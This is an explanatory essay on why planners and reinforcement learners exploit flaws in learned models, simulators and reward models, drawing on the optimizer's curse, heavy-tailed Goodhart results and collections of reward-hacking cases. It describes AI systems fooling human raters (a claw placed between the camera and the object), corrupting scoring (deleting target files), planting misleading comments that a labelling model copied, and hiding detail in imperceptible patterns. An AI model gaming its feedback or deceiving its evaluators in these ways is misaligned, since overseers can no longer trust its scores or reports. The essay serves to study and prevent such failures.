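# Model exploitation by planners and simulator exploitation by model-free learners

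## Planners, model-free learners and what scores them

Planners and model-free reinforcement learners are both optimizers, meaning procedures that search for actions, plans or rules of behaviour with a high score. A planner uses a model of its environment to predict the consequences of candidate actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. A model-free learner tries actions without predicting their consequences and shifts towards those that earned more reward. Both can settle on behaviour that scores well only because of a flaw in whatever computes the score.

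Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran a planner on a learned model of two rooms joined by a door. The model predicted that the plan would reach the goal, but when executed, it ended on the wrong side of the wall. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a reinforcement learner trained in a simplified simulator of a robotic fish and converged on a small, fast flutter. The simulator's fluid equations did not distinguish the flutter from a large, slow stroke, and the real motor did not reproduce the rapid oscillation the learner commanded.

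The failed plan is a case of model exploitation, because the error is in a model fitted to data. The flutter is a case of simulator exploitation, because the error is in a program whose rules people wrote. The two cases are obviously alike, but there are two views of how deep the resemblance goes. On one view, any optimizer will exploit whatever supplies its feedback, and the cases differ only in detail. On the other, the depth of the resemblance depends on what supplies the feedback, whether fresh experience can correct it, and how hard the optimizer searches.

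### States, actions, reward and return

Stanford's 2025 lecture slides *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* give a toy example of a walker on a hill that rises to the right and ends in a cliff. Suppose the walker starts at position 0, and the height of the ground equals the position up to the summit at position 4. Position 5 is over the edge.

The *state* is the walker's position. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a state more exactly as the smallest set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of what happened before. The *actions* are to step left, step right or stay. The *reward* is a number the walker receives after each action. Here it is the height of the ground, with −10 for a fall, which also ends the episode. A *policy* is a rule that maps the walker's observations to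 its actions. The *return* is the total reward over an episode.

Over six steps, the policy "go right to the summit, then stay" collects 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18. The policy "always go right" collects 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 − 10 = 0.

Real problems have the same parts but involve more numbers. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot. Each observation is 24 numbers, mostly joint angles, speeds and accelerations. Each action is eight joint positions, and the reward is how far the body has moved in the desired direction since the previous step.

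In general form, the aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where r is the reward for action a in state s at time t, and the discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. The expectation E depends on the policy and also on T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. T belongs to the environment. Swap in a different T and the same policy has a different return, which is where all the trouble in this subject starts: the optimizer raises J under one T, and people want it high under another.

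### How a planner uses a learned model

A planner that starts without a model has to get one from data. The usual procedure, as the Stanford slides lay it out, runs like this:

1. Run some policy, even a random one, and record what happened as triples of state, action and next state.
2. Fit a model to the triples by shrinking the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded next state.
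3. Propose many sequences of actions.
4. Run each sequence through the model, feeding every predicted state back in to predict the one after it.
5. Add up the predicted rewards and keep the best sequence.
6. Execute it, or execute only the beginning and plan again from wherever that led. The replanning version goes by the name of model-predictive control.

Blind guessing at step 3 works badly when sequences are long. The cross-entropy method is a common improvement. It samples sequences from a probability distribution, scores them, refits the distribution to the top scorers, and repeats. The planner in the two-room task samples 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and refits to the best 30 each time, so it scores 9,000 candidates per problem. The score is the distance between the predicted future and an image of the goal, measured in a vision network's internal features rather than in pixels.

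To apply these steps to the hill, suppose the recorded data cover only positions 0 to 3. A model that fits them perfectly will predict that each step right adds one unit of height, with no cliff. "Always go right" then has a predicted return of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, against 18 for stopping at the summit. The planner chooses "always go right", and the walker goes over the edge. Tian and colleagues call a plan like this *adversarial*, meaning that the model predicts it will reach the goal but it doesn't when executed. The search itself worked correctly, because it returned the highest-scoring candidate.

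### How a model-free learner uses a simulator

A model-free learner learns without a model of its environment. In the simplest version, a policy-gradient method, it runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, adds up the reward that followed each action, and compares the sum with an average. It makes actions that did better than average more probable and the others less probable, then repeats the process with the new policy. Many such learners add a *critic*, a learned estimate of future return, so they can judge an action before the episode ends. A critic is not a model of the environment, because it predicts reward rather than what the environment will do next.

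Model-free learning takes many trials. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two Lego-stacking experiments in which a model-free learner needed a little over two hours of interaction and a comparable method built on learned models needed about ten minutes. Walking on two legs is much harder. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on hardware, with wear and falls. Model-free learners are therefore usually trained in simulators, which are physics engines that run faster than real time, with many copies of the robot in parallel. There are exceptions, such as the robot of Lupu and colleagues, which walked competently after about an hour of learning directly on the hardware.

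A model-free learner receives a stream of observations and rewards from a simulator, and nothing in it shows which come from sound physics and which from a shortcut in the code. If the programmer of a hill simulator forgot the cliff, trials of "always go right" would earn 21, and the updates would make that policy more and more likely. On the real hill, the walker would then fall off the same cliff as before, but for a different reason. The planner had no data from position 5 and extrapolated, while the learner had plenty of experience there, all of it from a simulator in which the ground continues.

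### A model-free learner inside a learned model

A model-free learner can practise in a learned model just as it would in a physics engine, and the Stanford slides list this as a standard alternative to planning. The name "model-free" then describes only how the policy improves. Levine and colleagues treat exploitation as the same problem whether the model is used for planning or for training a policy, since both involve searching for high reward under the model.

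*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports the mixed case with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The learned model is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands. The policies trained on 4,096 imagined robots at a time, with no access to a physics engine, and Singh then tested them in a physics engine. A policy trained in the original developers' released model fell in 10% of episodes. Policies trained in three models that Singh had rebuilt from a short recording fell in every episode, although their returns in imagination were higher (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for the policy from the released model).

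So the type of optimizer and the *feedback source*, meaning whatever computes the outcomes and scores that the optimizer sees, can vary separately:

| | Learned model | Hand-written simulator | Physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The two-room task | A chess program that searches with the rules of the game | Not directly: the world shows only the outcome of the action taken |
| Model-free learner | ANYmal D | The robotic fish | The Open Ant, learning on hardware |

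The two-room planner and the fish differ in both optimizer and feedback source, so either could explain a difference in their results. A comparison with the mixed case avoids this ambiguity because only one of the two changes.

### What supplies the feedback and where the result must work

The *target environment* is where the behaviour is meant to work. It is sometimes also the feedback source, but when the two differ, the "true" environment could mean either.

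Tian and colleagues report a "true cost" for each plan, which they get by executing it in a simulator. This cost is true relative to the learned model, which is the right comparison for their purpose, but it doesn't measure how the plan would perform on a physical robot. In Singh's audit, the recorded data came from one simulator, Isaac Lab, and the test ran in another, which Singh built by hand. When Singh replayed recorded commands in the hand-built simulator, it matched the recording more closely than a forecast of no change for about 24 steps (half a second), but by 100 steps it matched less closely than that forecast. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the hand-built simulator, so it seems a fair test of walking. Singh used no hardware, so "fell in physics" here means "fell in the hand-built simulator".

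Every simulator of the physical world is a partial copy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy can do very well in simulation simply by exploiting modelling inaccuracies and odd corner cases in the program. The fish's designers, for example, fitted the fluid coefficients to swimming of moderate amplitude and frequency, and outside that range the equations still return values, but inaccurate ones.

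In other cases the simulator is the target. Lupu and colleagues point to backgammon and Go, where a program can capture the exact dynamics. A video game is also its own target. If players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learn to "surf" on top of boxes, they do something the designers did not intend, but they do not violate the game's physics, because the game engine defines it. When a player is instead trained inside a model fitted to a video game such as Doom, the real game is the target, and the model represents it imperfectly.

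Source and target are closest when learning happens on a physical robot, but they may still differ. The Open Ant's reward is calculated from markers tracked by an overhead webcam, so tracking errors could make the reward wrong.

### Three tests for exploitation

People use "exploitation" loosely, for almost any policy that disappoints after deployment. The word is more useful if three things have to hold:

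- The feedback source is wrong about the target environment, or leaves out something that matters.
- Optimization moved the behaviour towards that flaw, as opposed to merely running into it.
- The result is worse in the target environment than behaviour the optimizer could otherwise have found, or it is not what the designers intended.

The two-room planner meets all the criteria. Tian and colleagues traced the flaw to position labels in the training data that disagree with the images. They executed the plan after every round of the search, so they could see the planner find a working plan and then replace it with one that failed. In all 61 problems where they could compare the two, the later, failing plan had the better predicted score, which is direct evidence that the search moved towards the flaw.

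Ordinary prediction error meets only the condition about the feedback source. Every learned model has errors, but most never matter because no plan with a high predicted return goes near them. The direction of the error also matters. Ibarz and colleagues define model exploitation by errors that are "erroneously optimistic". In the hill example, a model that wrongly puts a pit at position 3 would keep the walker off the summit. That is a loss, but the search has moved away from the error rather than towards it. A return below the prediction is not enough for exploitation either, because a plan with a predicted return of 21 and an actual return of 17 may still be the best one available.

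Compounding error is easy to confuse with exploitation, but it doesn't require an optimizer. A model that runs on its own predictions carries each small mistake into the next step, and the predicted and real paths can diverge quickly after a foot or a gripper makes contact. Singh fed recorded joint commands to the learned models, so nothing was searching for a high score, and the error still grew. Between 1 step and 368 steps, the released model's error rose from 0.12 to 0.72, in units of each quantity's normal spread, while the error of a model trained on a small sample rose from 0.13 to 8.3. Compounding error alone can make a long plan fail. To reduce it, Ibarz and colleagues recommend training on several steps at once, shorter horizons and frequent replanning. Against exploitation, they recommend broader data, retraining wherever the model proves wrong, and some measure of the model's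 uncertainty, though they find that replanning helps with recovery there too.

In the case of the falling ANYmal policies, the model's flaw and the harm are clear, but it is less certain that training moved the policies towards the flaw. The recording has 10,000 rows and no falls, and the rebuilt models ended at most 0.2% of imagined episodes in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 physics episodes. The failed policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model. Singh reads this as reinforcement learning finding the region where the model errs in the policy's favour, which is probably right. The higher imagined returns are weaker support than they look, because the released model had a penalty for uncertainty and the rebuilt ones did not, which may explain part of the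 gap. Better evidence would be a single policy whose imagined return rises during training while its return in physics drops.

The clause about intention covers games and other cases where the simulator is the target. Because the source and target are the same program, there can be no mismatch between them, and only the designers' purpose separates an exploit from a clever strategy. Deciding whether a behaviour is an exploit is therefore partly a matter of opinion, unlike deciding whether an agent has walked off a cliff.

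## The case that every optimizer exploits whatever scores it

The view that exploitation is common to all optimizers rests on the fact that when scores are imperfect, the top-scoring option's score tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who rank alternatives by their estimated value, but remarked that other optimization-based processes work similarly. A long record of cases, from evolutionary algorithms to language models, also supports the view.

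### Choosing the top score also selects for error

Write the score of a plan as

U = V + X,

where V is the plan's true value, meaning its return in the target environment, and X is the error. Suppose that each plan's error is zero on average, so that no plan gets a systematically flattering score.

An optimizer picks the plan with the highest score, so the chosen plan's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best plan. The best plan's score equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as the chosen plan's. So on average the chosen plan's score is at least as high as its own true value, and strictly higher unless the optimizer picks the best plan every time.

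Suppose first that all plans are equally good and the errors are standard normal (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1). The winner is then the plan whose error raises its score the most. Its expected error is about 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. The two-room planner's 9,000 candidates would give about 3.8 if they were independent. But the search drew later candidates from near earlier winners, and similar plans share much of their error, so the effective number of independent candidates was smaller.

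Now let the plans differ in quality. If true values and errors are independent, normal and centred on zero, the expected true value of a plan with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u · σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(X)),

where σ² stands for variance. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's score is error on average. With both variances set to 1, the figures are:

| Plans scored | Winner's error if all plans are equally good | Winner's score if plans differ | Part that is true value | Part that is error |
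|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

This argument applies to any type of optimizer or feedback source. For a planner, X is the gap between predicted and actual return. For a learner in a physics engine, it is the gap between the return in simulation and the return on the robot. For a learner on the robot itself, it includes the effects of lucky trials and faulty sensors. A model-free learner never compares 1,000 policies and picks one, but its updates amount to selection in small steps. Repeating a trial averages out luck but not a flaw in the simulator, because the same policy will get the same inflated reward every time.

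The effect is larger when the alternatives are closer in value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for an example with three alternatives and standard normal errors, replacing smaller ones from a faulty simulation. If the alternatives are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If neighbouring alternatives differ by 1, the shortfall is 0.54, and the best one is chosen 73% of the time. If they differ by 3, the shortfall is 0.07, and the best one is chosen 98% of the time. A planner that has refined its candidates over many rounds is probably near the case of equal alternatives, since most of its remaining candidates are almost as good as the best one.

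Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It treats each true value as a draw from a common population and pulls every estimate towards the population's average, more strongly when the estimate is noisy. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describes a paper, published a year later than Smith and Winkler's, that overlapped heavily with theirs and also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

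### When overestimation does harm

Scoring more plans makes the planner's estimate of its chosen plan less accurate, but the selection argument doesn't prove that the plan itself gets worse. When all the plans are equally good, picking the luckiest one loses no value. When they differ, the true value of the chosen plan still rises with more search, from 1.09 with 10 plans to 2.29 with 1,000.

The Bayesian correction does not change the choice in this case either. It halves every score without changing their order, so the planner executes the same plan and only predicts the result more accurately. The scores contain error, but the planner does not exploit it, because no other way of choosing from the same scores would do better on average. A separate theorem addresses whether a wrong model must also rank some worse policy above a better one.

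Selection does harm only if the errors have some further property. The simplest is being larger for some plans than for others. Suppose a planner can choose among 100 familiar plans, which its data cover well, and 100 unfamiliar ones. True values are standard normal in both groups, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones.

The best familiar plan will score about 2.5 and be worth about that much. The best unfamiliar plan will score about 7.9 but be worth only about 0.8, because on average only a tenth of an unfamiliar plan's score is true value. The planner will almost certainly pick the unfamiliar plan, so it would do about three times as well if it could choose only from familiar ones.

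The Bayesian correction helps here because it divides the unfamiliar scores by ten and leaves the familiar ones almost unchanged, so a familiar plan scores highest. But it only works if someone knows which plans are unfamiliar, which is why a planner needs some measure of its model's uncertainty.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones almost never happen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what changes when very large errors are more likely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

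A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Financial returns are an example. If the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is most likely because one of them is very large, rather than because both are fairly large.

Kwa and colleagues model selection as taking any plan whose score clears a bar t, and then raising the bar. If error and true value are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, they prove that

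E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

When the error is heavy-tailed, plans that score above a very high threshold are no better on average than plans picked at random. The proof requires slightly more than a heavy tail, but the common heavy-tailed distributions qualify. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected plans grows without limit as the threshold rises.

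Suppose a good plan has a true value of 3, a mediocre plan has a true value of 0, and a plan must score at least 10 to be selected. The good plan needs an error of at least 7, and the mediocre one needs at least 10. If the errors are standard normal, the good plan is about 170 billion times as likely to reach the threshold. If the probability of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, the good plan is only about three times as likely to reach it. Its advantage shrinks to about 10% at a threshold of 100 and about 1% at 1,000. At that point, nearly every plan that reaches the threshold does so because of a huge error, and huge errors are as common among mediocre plans as among good ones.

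One natural reply is to keep the optimizer on a leash. When developers train a language model on human preferences, they fit a *reward model* to people's judgements, train the language model to score well on it, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is large if the new policy P often does things that were very rare under the old policy Q. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors there are policies with as high an average score as anyone likes and a divergence as close to zero as anyone likes.

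Their construction puts a small probability, c/t, on outcomes that score above t. This raises the average score by at least about c, whatever t is. With c = 10 and the 1/x³ tail again, setting t = 1,000 gives a policy that produces an extreme outcome one time in 100, and the divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it does so one time in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003, although the gain in average score is no smaller. The construction doesn't work with normal errors, because an outcome above 1,000 is so rare under the old policy that the policy with t = 1,000 would have a divergence of about 5,000. The proof shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both keep growing.

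They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with one open-source reward model, and 30,000 strings of random tokens with that model and a smaller one. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the first model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found no scores extreme enough to suggest heavy tails. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The tests also provide little evidence about physics engines or dynamics models, whose errors could be distributed quite differently.

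### Errors that depend on true value

Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance falls once a language model is optimized far enough against a small reward model. If the errors in reward models are light-tailed, harder optimization should keep improving true performance. Kwa and colleagues think performance falls anyway because error and true value are not independent.

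Kwa and colleagues give an example in which every plan's error averages zero and neither the errors nor the true values are heavy-tailed. True values are standard normal. Plans worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other plans have no error. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling plan, because excellent plans have no error to raise their scores. Raising the score threshold from 1.5 to 3 cuts the average true value of the plans that clear it from about 0.7 to about 0.34. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the threshold keeps rising. It actually approaches 1, because the middling plans with true values nearest 1 need the smallest errors to clear the threshold. Under either limit, searching harder for high scores still yields middling plans.

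Dependence between error and true value is probably the most important of these conditions for planners and robots. If the two are independent, plans that score above a threshold can't be worse on average than plans picked at random, even with heavy tails. In many of the failures people worry about, the chosen plan is worse than a random one. The walker on the hill, for example, would have done better standing still. For selection to produce such failures reliably, the model has to overestimate bad plans the most.

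That can happen because data collected by a cautious policy contain few disasters, so the model learns least about the actions that cause them. The behaviour that exploits the error may also prevent the behaviour that earns real value. The robotic fish, for example, cannot flutter and make large, slow strokes at the same time.

The general argument is strongest as a claim about the direction of the effect, not its size. Any optimizer that selects on an imperfect score also selects for errors in that score, and more search increases the error it selects. The amount of damage depends on how the errors are distributed, which the optimizer's curse alone does not determine.

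### The record across fields

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms copy candidate solutions with random changes, usually score them, and keep the high scorers as parents of the next generation. They use neither a learned model nor reinforcement learning updates, so they help test whether exploitation is specific to one method.

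Several of the cases involve rare, enormous errors, roughly as in a heavy-tailed distribution. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a hard problem but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once. The controllers were applying forces so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the program calculated no stress on the aircraft or pilot. In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm returned one with all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model and ran the search again, but the new solution broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

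Software repair produced similar results. One evolutionary program, meant to fix bugs in other programs, scored each candidate fix by how closely the repaired program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the target files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to the rest of machine learning, with 26 cases representing the work of more than 100 researchers. The sources of feedback vary widely. In one case, people watched video clips of a simulated claw and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. The learner moved the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding it. In another, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second language model labelled the skills each puzzle needed. The first model started adding comments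 that listed skills the code did not use, and the second copied those skills into its labels.

The case furthest from planning and reinforcement learning is CycleGAN, a system of neural networks that translates images from one style to another and back, because its training involves no actions and no environment. The networks were trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and then rebuild the photographs from the maps. A map leaves out so much that rebuilding the photograph in detail should be impossible, but the networks encoded the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. A cluster of black dots on a white roof reappeared intact in the rebuilt photograph, although the map showed plain grey there.

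The collection also includes a Doom-playing policy trained inside a learned model, simulated players of hide-and-seek and StarCraft, and an evolved circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers. Dharna and colleagues conclude from the collection that the same phenomenon appears in language processing, reinforcement learning, supervised learning and artificial evolution.

The best evidence for this view is that different optimizers have found nearly the same exploit. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed over the ground and got tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes in a two-dimensional simulator. Walking robots provide a second such pair. These repeats make more sense if the exploit is a feature of the score, available to any search that gets near it, than if it is a quirk of a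 particular algorithm.

### Cases without a denominator

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how many runs these cases came from. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in their field, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues posted an open call and approached researchers they knew or suspected had a good story. Sixteen of their cases are new and ten come from the public record. In the call, they asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, so people had no reason to send accounts of simulators that worked fine.

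A collection put together this way can show that exploitation occurs under many kinds of optimizer, but not how often. It would look the same if one run in three went wrong or one in 10,000. It may also understate the problem. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the version that worked, so most exploits may never reach print. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. That would be an improvement, but it could miss exploits that no longer surprise experienced researchers.

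The totals also overstate the number of relevant cases. Two of Lehman and colleagues' four categories, solutions that exceeded expectations and solutions that resemble biology, are mostly not exploits. Dharna and colleagues' collection includes the Go program AlphaGo for playing a brilliant move. They file 12 of their 26 cases directly under reward hacking, their term for earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Only one of the 12, the Doom case, uses a learned model of an environment as the source of feedback, and its optimizer was an evolutionary algorithm. None of the 12 involves a planner searching a learned model, so evidence about planners has to come from experiments such as the two-room task.

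Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers set a system up to see whether it would misbehave. Nearly all their cases arose while somebody was trying to do something else, so one source of bias is smaller than it might have been.

How much the missing denominator matters depends on which general claim is being made. The recorded cases are enough to show that no type of optimizer is immune, since that takes only one solid case per type. They can't establish that any optimizer will exploit its feedback source whenever there is a flaw to exploit, and some of them count against that stronger claim. For example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft, starting from a model that had learned by imitating videos of human players. When rewarded for obtaining items, the agent found a glitch in the recipe book that put an item in its inventory without crafting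 it. When the researchers started instead from a version trained only on the first few minutes of human games, where players reliably make basic tools, the agent did not end up using the glitch. They suspect that it already had a strong enough habit of crafting the items properly.

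## The case that the learning setup decides

Both Minecraft agents trained in the same game, which had a glitch in its recipe book, but only one ended up using the glitch. The agents differed in the model that the researchers started from. Cases like this support the view that exploitation depends on how people set up the learning, and that knowing only that an agent is an optimizer does little to predict whether it will exploit a flaw.

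In this argument, a harmful exploit needs three things: a feedback source that is wrong somewhere, a search that reaches the error, and no correction before the result counts. If any one is missing, the harm doesn't happen or doesn't last. Designers have some control over all three. On this view, a planner that sends a walker off a cliff is evidence about that planner's data and training schedule, and only weak evidence about optimizers in general.

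### Errors that the search never reaches

Where a feedback source is wrong depends on how people built it. A chess program that searches using the game's rules makes no errors about how the pieces move. A learned model makes many such errors, but whoever collects the data can cover the places a planner is likely to go. On the hill, a few recorded falls at position 5 would probably have been enough for the model to include the cliff.

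An error also has no effect until the optimizer finds it. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 has a badly inflated score. A planner that scores 10 plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and one that scores 9,000 has a 59% chance. Real planners don't sample blindly, and a search that climbs towards high scores may find it much sooner, but designers choose the search method too. When a planner has no good estimate of its model's uncertainty, Ibarz and colleagues suggest also modeling the distribution of the training data and confining the optimization to it. They found this particularly effective with models fitted around a small number of recorded trajectories.

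Levine and colleagues give a bound, taken from earlier work, that shows why staying close to the data helps. Let J(π) be a policy's actual return and Ĵ(π) the return that the model predicts. Let ε(m) be the distance between the model's predictions and the true dynamics, and ε(π) the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Both are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Then

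J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − [ 2γ r(max) (ε(m) + 2ε(π)) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r(max) ε(π) / (1 − γ) ],

where r(max) is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can have a return above 10. With a model error of 0.01 and a policy that behaves exactly as the data collector did, the actual return is at most 1.8 below the prediction. If the policy departs from the data by 0.1, the bound allows a shortfall of 41.8, which exceeds the whole range of possible returns, so it guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing even for a policy that never departs from the data, because it allows a shortfall of 198 when the highest possible return is 100.

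The bound therefore supports the setup view in principle, because designers partly control both distances, but in practice it guarantees little over long horizons. It also covers only the worst case, and a policy can move far from its data without performing badly.

### Finding out by acting

People in the field usually explain the difference by whether errors get corrected. A learner that acts in the target environment tries an action it overrates, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. A planner with a frozen model gets the same poor result, but its model doesn't change, so it makes the same plan again.

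Levine and colleagues describe this correction as happening naturally in ordinary reinforcement learning. It can't happen in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recorded data. They make this point about model-free learners, whose critics can overrate unfamiliar actions just as a dynamics model can. The important distinction here is therefore between optimizers that get fresh experience and those that don't, and both groups include planners and model-free learners.

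A result about imitation shows how much the source of the data can matter. Suppose that a learner copies an expert and picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations like those it trained on. If it trained only on recordings of the expert, the best available guarantee on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the expert also labels the situations that the learner itself gets into, the guarantee grows as Hε. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, and ignoring constants, the first guarantee allows 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second allows one. The first is so much weaker because one mistake can take the learner into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode. These mistakes aren't exploitation, because the learner isn't searching for a high score. But an optimizer that leaves its data has the same problem,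 and its search for a high score also gives it an incentive to leave.

The robotic grasping system QT-Opt also provides some practical support. It learned effective strategies from about 500,000 logged attempts, and further practice on the robots still improved it considerably. This is consistent with the idea that acting corrects overestimates, although more data of any kind might have helped.

### Selection and control

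Abram Demski drew a more general distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process can try any option, get feedback, and then try another, and only the final choice matters. An algorithm that tests one setting of a neural network's weights after another is doing selection. A *control* process gets a single path. A heat-seeking missile can adjust its course in flight, but it can't go back to the launcher to compare routes, and each turn affects which turns are possible later. *Control vs Selection*, a later post by another writer, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back.

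A planner first selects among plans inside its model, where it can evaluate any number of them, and then acts in the world, where it can take only one path. Demski points out that such a system's success can be measured in two separate ways, by how well it finds high-value options within its model and by how well it achieves its goals in the real environment. The two-room planner did very well on the first measure but failed on the second.

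A model-free learner in a simulator also does both selection and control, but at different times. During training it can run the same situation thousands of times, which is selection. After deployment the finished policy acts without being able to go back and retry, which is control. Demski also observes that reinforcement learning grew out of an interest in agents that learn as they act, but that people very often use it offline to train an agent before deploying it. The standard contrast, in which a model-free learner finds out when it is wrong, therefore holds for an agent that learns in the target environment but not for the robotic fish, whose trials all took place in the flawed simulator.

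Correcting errors through trials in the target environment can also do harm, because these trials are control, meaning that each action has real consequences. Demski's example is the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull provides information, but the gambler also wins or loses real money. Similarly, a learner in the target environment discovers flaws in its estimates by acting on them, which is acceptable if the result is a dropped Lego brick but much less so if it is a fall from a cliff.

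Demski calls the distinction a rough clustering and admits to being somewhat confused about it, so it can't support a proof, but it helps locate the risk. Optimizing against repeated evaluations is safe when they happen in the target environment or a close match. The risk comes from selecting hard in one environment and then acting once in another.

### Agents that do not aim at the score

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker made a more radical argument in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) about proposed designs for advanced AI in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* evaluates them. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, a plan that fools the grader meets that goal better than an honest plan with a lower grade. For example, if the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor will look for plans with high predictions, and it will produce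 diamonds only if that is the easiest way to get a high prediction.

They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version she makes him care about her evaluation of how hard he works, and in the other she makes him care about working hard. The two boys behave alike at first. But the first boy keeps learning about his mother, and he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates time he spends near the teacher more highly than it deserves. He starts to spend more time there. The second boy has no reason to look for flaws in anyone's ratings.

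Turner and Baker are about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and they conclude that designers should stop building agents that need one. They attribute the extreme form of the optimizer's curse to two design choices: making the grade the agent's goal and searching over all possible plans for the best one. They argue that an agent can be capable without either.

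They allow that such an agent may sometimes misjudge a plan. Someone choosing among three research directions might be grumpy while considering the second and wrongly reject it. The error would be modest because the person considers few options and isn't searching for the most misleading one.

The argument's weak point is its distinction between valuing something and optimizing an estimate of it. The boy who values hard work still has to compare plans, presumably by estimating how much work each would involve. If he compares enough of them, he will tend to pick one that he overrates, whatever his motives. His motives can still change which plans he thinks of. The argument is therefore much more convincing as a claim about how an agent generates plans than as a claim that good motives make selection harmless.

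Turner and Baker do not endorse simply searching less hard as a solution. They doubt an agent that takes any plan scoring above a threshold, because bad plans may clear the threshold too. They also doubt one that picks at random from the top fraction of some starting distribution of plans, because nobody knows which distribution or fraction would be safe. In a comment under the post, Turner says he has no proposal for keeping the benefits of search without its risks.

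The argument is also limited to how a finished agent makes decisions, and Turner and Baker say explicitly that they aren't criticizing the use of a grader in training. It applies directly to the two-room planner, which only searches for plans with a good predicted score, but not to the robotic fish. The fish's policy never uses the simulator's score when it picks a stroke. The training updates did use the score, and they still pushed the policy towards the flutter.

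*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR AI, gives a better statement of the setup view for training. It considers a main system and a "helper" that supervises or checks it. Exploitation is more likely when the helper's output is the training signal, and less likely when the main system is optimized for something largely independent of that output. For example, a tool that inspects a network after training does not affect the updates. The same flawed evaluator can therefore be risky as a source of reward but fairly safe as an occasional check. The likelihood of exploitation also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computation it has for developing an exploit.

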